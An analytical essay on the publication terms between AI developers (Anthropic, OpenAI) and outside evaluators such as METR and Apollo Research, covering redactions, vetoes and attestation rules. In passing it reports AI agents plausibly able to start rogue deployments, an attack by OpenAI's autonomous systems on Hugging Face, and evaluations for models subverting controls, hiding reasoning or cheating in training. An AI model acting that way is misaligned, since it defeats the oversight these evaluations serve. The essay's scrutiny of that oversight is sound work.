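### METR as a judge of Anthropic's redactions

In August 2025, Anthropic sent METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would take harmful actions on its own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The draft was mainly about Claude Opus 4. METR received both the full text and the redacted version that Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages that would have made misuse easier, or that would have exposed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on whether the cuts were appropriate.

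This reversed the usual roles, since the evaluator read the developer's report and told the public whether the removals were fair. METR applied four criteria in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and used them again in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Criterion | What METR asked | Verdict in October 2025 | Verdict in March 2026 |
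|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly small cuts, all marked in the text, about training methods, data filtering, differences between models and the state of internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit the removed text? | Yes, for both misuse and commercial sensitivity | Broadly yes. Anthropic labeled four passages as intellectual property, though one held only commercially sensitive material. It labeled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security |
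| Balance | Do the cuts balance the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes. Publishing the text would have brought little or no benefit | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the cuts bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Only the estimates of training scale and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to METR's assessment | The hidden text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

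A reader who saw only the blacked-out passage could not tell that its label was slightly wrong or that part of it was harmless. However, METR could only recommend changes, and Anthropic made the final decision on what to publish.

As worded, METR's materiality criterion covered only redactions connected to a disagreement. But hidden evidence matters just as much when it is the reason for agreeing, as it was in one case from METR's 2025 work. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It supported this partly with a confidential estimate of the growth in effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same performance from a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarize the hidden evidence. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared such an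 estimate with METR, so readers know that the estimate exists and that METR gave it weight. METR had learned something about Anthropic's method but, like readers, could not directly verify the number.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. It published the questions but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers. A single volunteer's account is weak evidence that developers are not lying about their safety testing, although *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, presents the interview as a good answer to the worry that they might.

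METR's written follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could publish this correction even though the checklist answers stayed private.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they did not endorse every concern their reviewers had raised. They thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. An evaluator that needs the developer's agreement on every point can end up negotiating its findings, but here each side published its own view.

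### Hidden evidence outside the redactions

The four criteria apply to passages that Anthropic wrote and then blacked out, not to facts that it left out of its report and gave METR privately. For the March 2026 review, METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to withdraw or soften objections. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and it dropped the point after Anthropic privately explained the cause. METR marked such cases as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that METR objected and that the objection was resolved with information they cannot see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published these answers.

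Sometimes a private answer later became public. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. The company did not report the score, but said it had little confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low. In its review of the original draft, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had since added information to its report that fully resolved the objection.

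METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, because all of the hidden evidence had been left out of the report rather than redacted. The argument depended substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarized, and METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A risk report with no redactions can therefore withhold more evidence than a redacted one, even if it looks more open.

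### The verdict of May 2026

METR concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "under 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with any probability from zero to almost one half.

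Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR wrote, citing Anthropic's system card, that all five had changed their answers. It later learned in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that the follow-up might have encouraged answers that implied less risk. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries.

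Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also raised a broader objection, that AI could dramatically speed up progress without full automation and that this could bring similar dangers. METR examined that question at Anthropic again in its November 2026 assessment.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible public reports that the model had automated an important field of research, despite months of public use. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. If METR had published only its agreement on the level of risk, readers might have thought it endorsed Anthropic's method.

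Much of the criticism relied on survey materials that Anthropic had shared privately. METR described the survey's title, an opening statement to staff about how Anthropic would use their answers, and a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It argued that this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic could have objected to METR disclosing details of an internal questionnaire, but it made no redactions.

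METR also changed how it recorded criticism that a developer had acted on. Anthropic revised its risk reports after reading METR's drafts. The revisions improved the reports but made some of METR's criticism out of date. In October 2025, METR published a single version of its review, with 9 minor and 3 significant objections, and disclosed in a footnote that an earlier draft had contained 17 minor and 6 significant ones. In 2026, it published two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one that took the revisions into account, with a list of the objections it had removed. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the original report. Without that version, a reader of the May review might not have learned that Anthropic had miscounted its survey.

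### Anthropic's powers over the reviews

In October 2025, a mutual non-disclosure agreement also required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication. METR said it had the same informal understanding with Anthropic as with OpenAI about the limits of this check. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review.

In March 2026, the publication review led to one change. METR rephrased a passage about the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to reveal less. METR still stated in the published text that the differences were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behavior was not strong evidence about the newer one, but it did not give their size. METR classed the objection as minor and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

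For both 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could also veto publication. The contract gave Anthropic much more power than it used. The reviews are evidence of how a narrower right would work, but only because Anthropic acted as though it had one. METR said Anthropic had the veto because the process was experimental, and it wanted future publication review to cover only redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto over a review that October.

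Anthropic's terms allowed METR to say publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders could have asked why an announced review never appeared. Publication review took little time. METR submitted the March review eight days before it came out and the May review eleven days before.

### How the Frontier Risk Report separated evidence from conclusions

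In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each AI company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, gave the length of the resulting report as over 300 pages. The process had four steps:

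1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose. It could have information removed, or published without its name.
4. METR wrote the public report and gave the companies a week's notice.

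The private reports let METR give each company its full findings before settling what the public could see. They also led the companies to make their main decisions about individual facts before METR had written the public text. This gave the companies less opportunity to bargain over wording than they would have had if they were approving a finished article.

METR published the uncomfortable conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have made them highly robust. No company had the right to block this conclusion, which METR described as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's claim that the companies had no editorial control was accurate on the narrow definition, but a company that disliked a conclusion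 could still withhold the facts readers needed to check it.

In a redaction statement at the front of the report, METR declared that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. If the report had needed to note an important removal, METR would have called the statement "qualified", a term financial auditors use when they approve accounts with a reservation. For readers who trust METR's judgment, the statement rules out an important undisclosed removal, but it does not show how much the companies removed.

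### The silent exit

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR revealing that it had taken part. Since the private reports came before this approval, a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then leave.

METR named four participating companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether there was ever another. If a fifth had joined, received a private report describing serious weaknesses in its monitoring, and withdrawn, the public would have taken the report on the other four as a picture of the industry, with the worst case missing. Every sentence in that report could still have been true, and METR could have issued the same redaction statement, because the statement covers only "the participating companies".

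A company that left silently could withdraw its own non-public evidence but, unlike one with a veto, could not stop METR from publishing about the other companies. Leaving was still stronger than a veto in one respect, because the company would not have to object to any particular sentence or give a reason. The option to leave also gave companies bargaining power even if none of them used it, because METR risked losing all of a company's non-public evidence each time it challenged a proposed redaction.

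There was a practical case for letting companies leave the pilot quietly. They had no template for such an exercise and no duty to join it, and some might have refused without that option. METR did not present the pilot as robust accountability.

### Self-restraint by the evaluator

METR's need for good relationships with the companies led to the silent exit and also affected what it wrote. In a footnote to the report, METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

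Some of this is ordinary editing, since a careful author drops weak, marginal claims regardless of whom they embarrass. But the only dropped claims METR mentioned were unflattering to the companies, and it mentioned them while explaining how its relationships had affected its work. If METR kept equally weak claims that favored the companies, the report would be tilted in their favor. Readers cannot check this without seeing the discarded material.

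The lack of comparisons probably harmed readers more. A customer, an investor or a legislator would want to know which of the four companies controlled its agents least well. METR gave its relationships as the reason for not comparing them, but a company with poor safeguards benefits most from that omission. A better reason for caution might have been that the companies may not have disclosed the same things, so a ranking could have put the most open of them at a disadvantage.

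A contract cannot prevent an evaluator's self-restraint, because that restraint does not come from any right the developer holds. If a developer redacts something the evaluator wanted to publish, the evaluator may be able to report the removal. If the evaluator decides not to make a claim, there is no redaction to report. Even with complete freedom to publish, METR could have held back because it needed the companies to invite it again. It was already tentatively planning a similar exercise for late 2026.

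An evaluator that did not need future access could sign a contract giving the company full approval rights and still write a blunt report, leaving the company to decide whether to block it. Its draft might be franker than METR's even though its contract would be worse.

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and because it disclosed them, readers can take them into account. It also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. Such standards could reduce the pressure on evaluators. For example, if every participant had agreed in advance to publish the same facts about its monitoring, METR would not have had to choose whether to embarrass one of them.

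## Promises of editorial independence and the terms agreed in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and both companies spoke of letting evaluators publish freely. Agreements followed in October and November. Their publication terms are mostly better for evaluators than the earlier vetoes and approval rights. OpenAI agreed to much less access than its chief executive had promised, which also limits what its evaluators can find and report.

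### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quoted this commitment in order to attack it.

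Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed within days, using the phrase "editorial independence". On September 12, Sam Altman had matched the pledge on access.

NPR reported that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It added that only people inside the company during training would have had a chance to see it.

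Employee-like access and freedom to publish are hard to combine. A company lets employees see its secrets because they have to keep them, but an evaluator with the same access and complete freedom could publish them. The September phrases didn't settle which promise would take priority. Amodei's covered key findings, which an evaluator can publish in full even if the company removes the evidence behind them. "Editorial independence" comes from journalism, where it means that a newspaper's owner does not dictate what the paper prints. Under the narrow definition of editorial control, a developer could honor either phrase and still redact heavily.

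OpenAI soon added limits in its principles for assessors, published on September 22 and written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions. The wait is more reasonable for some findings than for others. OpenAI wanted assessors to test whether its safeguards survived jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them, and the usual case for responsible disclosure applies to successful jailbreaks. But OpenAI also wanted assessors to ask whether its training methods rewarded deception. Outsiders could do little to exploit that finding, so a delay would mostly let the company announce the problem and its solution together.

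The principles also shaped what the assessors would be asked to examine. OpenAI defined a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test, and a safety case as an argument that combines such claims to explain why the company is managing a risk adequately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a week later, also proposed that assessments should verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Testing specific claims helps protect a report's conclusions, because it is hard to blur a finding on whether the evidence supports a particular claim. However, a developer that writes the claims can avoid making one it expects to fail. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the developer's decisions.

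### The negotiations

Reuters reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks who declined to be named, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were publicly promising independence at the time. They feared that evaluators' embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear had some basis, since METR had examined internal models at four competing companies for a single report earlier that year.

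Reuters described two measures under discussion: the developer's employees might observe evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer might have to agree not to work at another at the same time. The second seems easier to accept, though few people have the skills for this work and the rule would leave fewer of them available. Observation could do more damage to an assessment, because an engineer who knows of gaps in a monitoring system will probably say less about them with a colleague from the legal department in the room.

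Neither measure deals with what an evaluator may publish. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information readers need to judge a model's risk can include what a developer considers crucial intellectual property. For example, the amount of computation used to develop a model helps an evaluator estimate how far it has advanced over the previous one, but a competitor would also like to know that amount. Even if both sides negotiate in good faith, they can disagree about whether to publish such a fact, and a general promise of independence gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

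The companies also had financial reasons to be careful. Both might soon go public and were seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars. A leaked training method could help a rival, and an alarming safety report could frighten investors. Fear of frightening investors is not a legitimate reason to redact anything, but outsiders would find it hard to detect if the company described every cut as protecting trade secrets.

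Reuters reported the companies' requests rather than the final terms, and noted that the discussions had changed quickly. Two days later, Anthropic announced terms that gave it less power than it had over METR's earlier reviews.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Six METR employees received access to Anthropic's internal tools and were given company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Under the terms it announced on October 15, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

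Anthropic held a veto over METR's reviews in March and May 2026 but never used it. Now that Anthropic has given up the veto, METR no longer needs to rely on that restraint. METR's right to criticize redactions is also unusually strong. If an evaluator can only say "Anthropic removed a paragraph here", readers have to guess whether the company had a good reason, but METR can tell them if it did not. METR had already judged the cuts in Anthropic's own risk reports, and it can now do the same for cuts to its own text, as long as it can explain its objection without revealing the hidden passage.

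It is less clear how narrow the permitted categories are. In its November 5 report on AI research at Anthropic, METR wrote that the company could redact "any non-public information". The report may have come under different terms from those announced three weeks earlier, or the categories may have been broad enough in practice to cover nearly everything METR saw. Anthropic's announcement gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and it is hard to describe how a company does AI research without mentioning either.

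Press coverage focused on Anthropic's lack of a veto. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) carried a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) said that METR could publish its conclusions freely, except for sensitive information. Both described the announcement fairly, but readers could easily have expected to see most of the evidence. In the November report, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

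Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors also understates the harm from the redactions. A bank supervisor reports to a regulator, which can see the full file and order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no such power and reports to no regulator that does. Its influence comes largely from what it tells the public, so a redaction reduces its influence more than secrecy reduces a bank supervisor's.

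Gyges went further, arguing that METR could not be a meaningful check at all because it had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had, and it was socially too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing.

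Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Those terms give Anthropic no veto and let evaluators criticize redactions, which partly answers the complaint about authority but not the one about friendship. Disclosing the ties helps readers allow for them, though readers would learn more if a second evaluator without such ties could examine the same evidence.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

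Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

There is at least one good reason for tighter control over SecureBio, since the details of its biological tests could help an attacker. That reason would not justify restricting, for example, an assessment of whether Anthropic follows its written safety procedures. METR's freedom to publish does not extend to the other evaluators, so readers told that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic need to know which one did the work.

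Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access, according to EconoTimes, which cited TechCrunch. Publication rights matter less when tests are repeatable, because other researchers can run them on the public version of a model. Few outsiders can repeat a study of internal records, so a report from an embedded evaluator may be the only account the public gets.

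### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A year earlier, OpenAI had said it reviewed and approved outside assessments. If the new terms work as announced, the company can no longer hold back a report just because it dislikes the text.

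Apollo's agreement shows most clearly how this works. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will assess four safety claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
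4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three. In each report, Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms that Mowshowitz quoted. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

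The rule about unfavorable findings is useful, but the word "simply" weakens it. Suppose Apollo found that one stage of training had taught a model to hide its reasoning. Publishing the finding would embarrass OpenAI and also reveal something confidential about how it trains models. OpenAI could object on confidentiality grounds without mentioning the embarrassment. Because the rule requires a confidentiality reason, it would stop the company from deleting a harsh sentence about information already in public, but it would help much less with an unpublished experiment.

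### How the attestation rule works

Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can independently establish that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks during training, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can search the records for the gap and, if it finds it, publish that finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If the records are missing or outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI may confirm the gap, explain that a second monitor was running, or refuse to give a statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that it could not confirm something relevant, but it still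 cannot publish the engineer's account as a finding.

Such a rule is reasonable because an employee may repeat a rumor, misunderstand another team's work or speak imprecisely. A formal statement gives the company a chance to correct mistakes and makes clear that the answer is the company's own. METR's written questions to developers worked partly this way.

The rule works worst when an employee knows something that the company would rather not confirm. Evaluators interview staff partly to check the company's official account, but the rule can let the company decide whether the public hears a conflicting one. A request for attestation may also reveal the source. If only three engineers knew about the monitoring gap, OpenAI could guess who had talked, even if Apollo named no one.

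OpenAI has to approve an employee before Apollo's evaluators can talk to them. If someone not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, they have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, NPR reported. Together, the two rules give OpenAI some control over whom Apollo hears from and what it can publish from those conversations. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not yet on the list.

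Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is the main protection against misuse, but its strength depends on how much detail Apollo can give. Readers would learn a great deal from "OpenAI declined to attest to a claim about gaps in monitoring" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one request for attestation." Apollo promises in its summary to explain how a refusal limits its conclusions, which suggests a more detailed disclosure, but OpenAI could still treat the details as confidential.

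### Transluce's report and the models it cannot discuss

Transluce agreed to a shorter, six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses internally to check how its models behave. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is more useful than permission to describe redactions alone, because redactions only remove evidence the evaluator has already seen, and a refusal of access can keep it from seeing the evidence at all.

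OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions on open grounds, but Transluce may say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also record the conditions it worked under in a standard format called AEF-1.

One restriction in the agreement goes beyond redaction. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released, and it may not publish results about any such model. If Transluce found the same fault in a released model and an internal one, it could report only the result for the released model. It would have to leave a fault found only in the internal model out of the public report.

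OpenAI has a commercial reason for this restriction, because competitors can learn from results on an unreleased model how far the company has advanced and what it is working on. The restriction on Transluce seems to be left over from the broader rule in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which made all outputs of unreleased models confidential.

Limiting outside reports to released models, though, is a poor choice for safety, because the reports would miss dangers that may appear earlier. In its September post, Apollo Research noted that some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI system may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. A misaligned model could, for example, start a rogue deployment or interfere with the training of its successor.

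The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access and redactions. In this respect, Amodei's banking comparison fits the arrangement better than it fits METR's position at Anthropic, because someone with authority over the company will read what the public cannot. But the committee belongs to the organization whose company Transluce is assessing, and readers may never learn what it did with the report. A warning to the committee could lead OpenAI to fix a dangerous model, but it would not help an outside researcher judge whether the fix worked.

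### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks, which can include attempts that cheat. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, read records of its attempts and examine what the monitors flagged. METR chooses its own priorities and experiments within the run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

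The scope is narrow, but OpenAI's largest run is a sensible place to look for new problems and not an obviously flattering choice. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, covering the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, following the exercise in which METR's staff tried to get past them.

Goodfire will use its own software to examine what happens inside models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he welcomed the help. He also passed on a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

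Declining such an offer would be some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire would still be advising a developer, not auditing it. If Goodfire helps OpenAI repair a training run and publishes only the technique, it may have done exactly what it agreed to do. Editorial independence matters much less for that kind of work than for an audit. OpenAI calls all four organizations "embedded assessors", which obscures the difference.

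### The terms compared

The table applies the five questions used earlier to separate the developers' rights. "Unclear" marks points that the announced terms leave open.

| Agreement | What can the developer change? | On what grounds? | Who has the last word? | May the evaluator say something is missing? | How long can it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, for comparison | Anything, up to blocking the whole report | None required | OpenAI | Terms are confidential without OpenAI's consent | No deadline |
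| Anthropic and METR | Evidence | Narrow categories, according to Anthropic. METR described a right over any non-public information in its November report | METR on conclusions, Anthropic on redactions | Yes, and whether the redaction is justified | Unclear |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators | Unclear, but they have weaker rights to publish than METR | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Evidence, including unconfirmed information from employees | Confidentiality, but not simply an unfavorable finding | Apollo on conclusions, probably OpenAI on redactions | Yes, including refusals to attest | OpenAI can request a delay |
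| OpenAI and Transluce | Evidence, and all results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce on the rest of the report. Disputes over redactions can go to a board committee | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No fixed limit announced |
| OpenAI and METR | Confidential information | Confidentiality | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI can request a delay |
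| OpenAI and Goodfire | Confidential information | Confidentiality | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI can request a delay |

The answer to the fourth question has changed the most since 2025. Under OpenAI's older excerpts, even the terms of the agreement were confidential, and METR noted OpenAI's approval rights in posts that OpenAI had approved. Apollo and Transluce announced their restrictions before producing any findings. OpenAI will find it harder to use a restriction unreasonably when readers already know it exists.

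The announced terms are weakest on timing. The pilots have fixed lengths, but the terms do not give a comparable limit for review after the work ends. OpenAI's word "request" also leaves room for disagreement. An evaluator can ordinarily refuse a request, but one that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be sued for publishing what the company asked it to remove. Transluce evidently expects OpenAI's requests to be binding, since it describes them as restrictions that could prevent it from sharing the full evidence for its claims.

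### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Before OpenAI announced the pilots, three researchers it had dismissed in October warned that it might retreat from its pledge. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to honor Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, or giving outside auditors much less access and a narrower scope.

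They were also concerned about OpenAI's remaining employees. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time for working with outsiders, and that their sudden dismissal had left colleagues unsure what they could safely say. This is their side of a dispute over why OpenAI fired them. Whoever was right, the fear they described would weaken an embedded assessment, because an evaluator with permission to interview engineers may learn little from those who are worried about losing their jobs.

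OpenAI continued to work with METR but gave its evaluators less than employee-like access. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He himself thought the agreements plausibly satisfied OpenAI's general pledge in the White House Accord. But OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the agreements and did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise.

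Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the access too limited. She told NPR that only two of the four evaluators appeared to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees "tell you what you're missing," she said. Slack would be valuable for the same reason, because evaluators can't request a document about a problem they don't know exists.

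OpenAI's strongest defense is that testing a particular safety claim may not require access to every internal conversation. Ahmad said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for assessing important claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. A company might reasonably want to learn how to protect its secrets before giving outsiders free access to its offices. That would justify starting with a pilot, but not describing it as the access Altman promised.

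Transluce said its access during the pilot was not comparable to an employee's and called the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Apollo Research titled its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* and said the pilot did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

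By December 4, Apollo was criticizing the scope more sharply. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Limited access to records is a serious problem for the kind of claims Apollo makes. One clear case would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but finding no case in a small part of the records would barely test it. If OpenAI limits Apollo to that small part, Apollo could have complete control over its wording and still be unable to say whether the company's models are safe. It could at least use its right to explain its limits, so that readers do not mistake an inconclusive report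 for a reassuring one.

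## A published conclusion with most of its evidence removed

Apollo Research may see too little of OpenAI's records to reach a firm conclusion. METR, by contrast, saw a great deal at Anthropic and reached its conclusions, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 examined Anthropic's internal practice rather than a model awaiting release. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. If models take over more of that work, each generation could arrive more quickly than the last, leaving outsiders less time to test it.

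### How METR reached its estimate

METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR still got more access than it had expected (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

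Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
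|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of the new pace, compared with the old | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth of the index since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other reasonable choices of analysis | none | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth of the index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | none reported |
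| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | about 80% | "substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Changing that assumption produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

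The 80% figure is METR's subjective estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of that increase. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautioned that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

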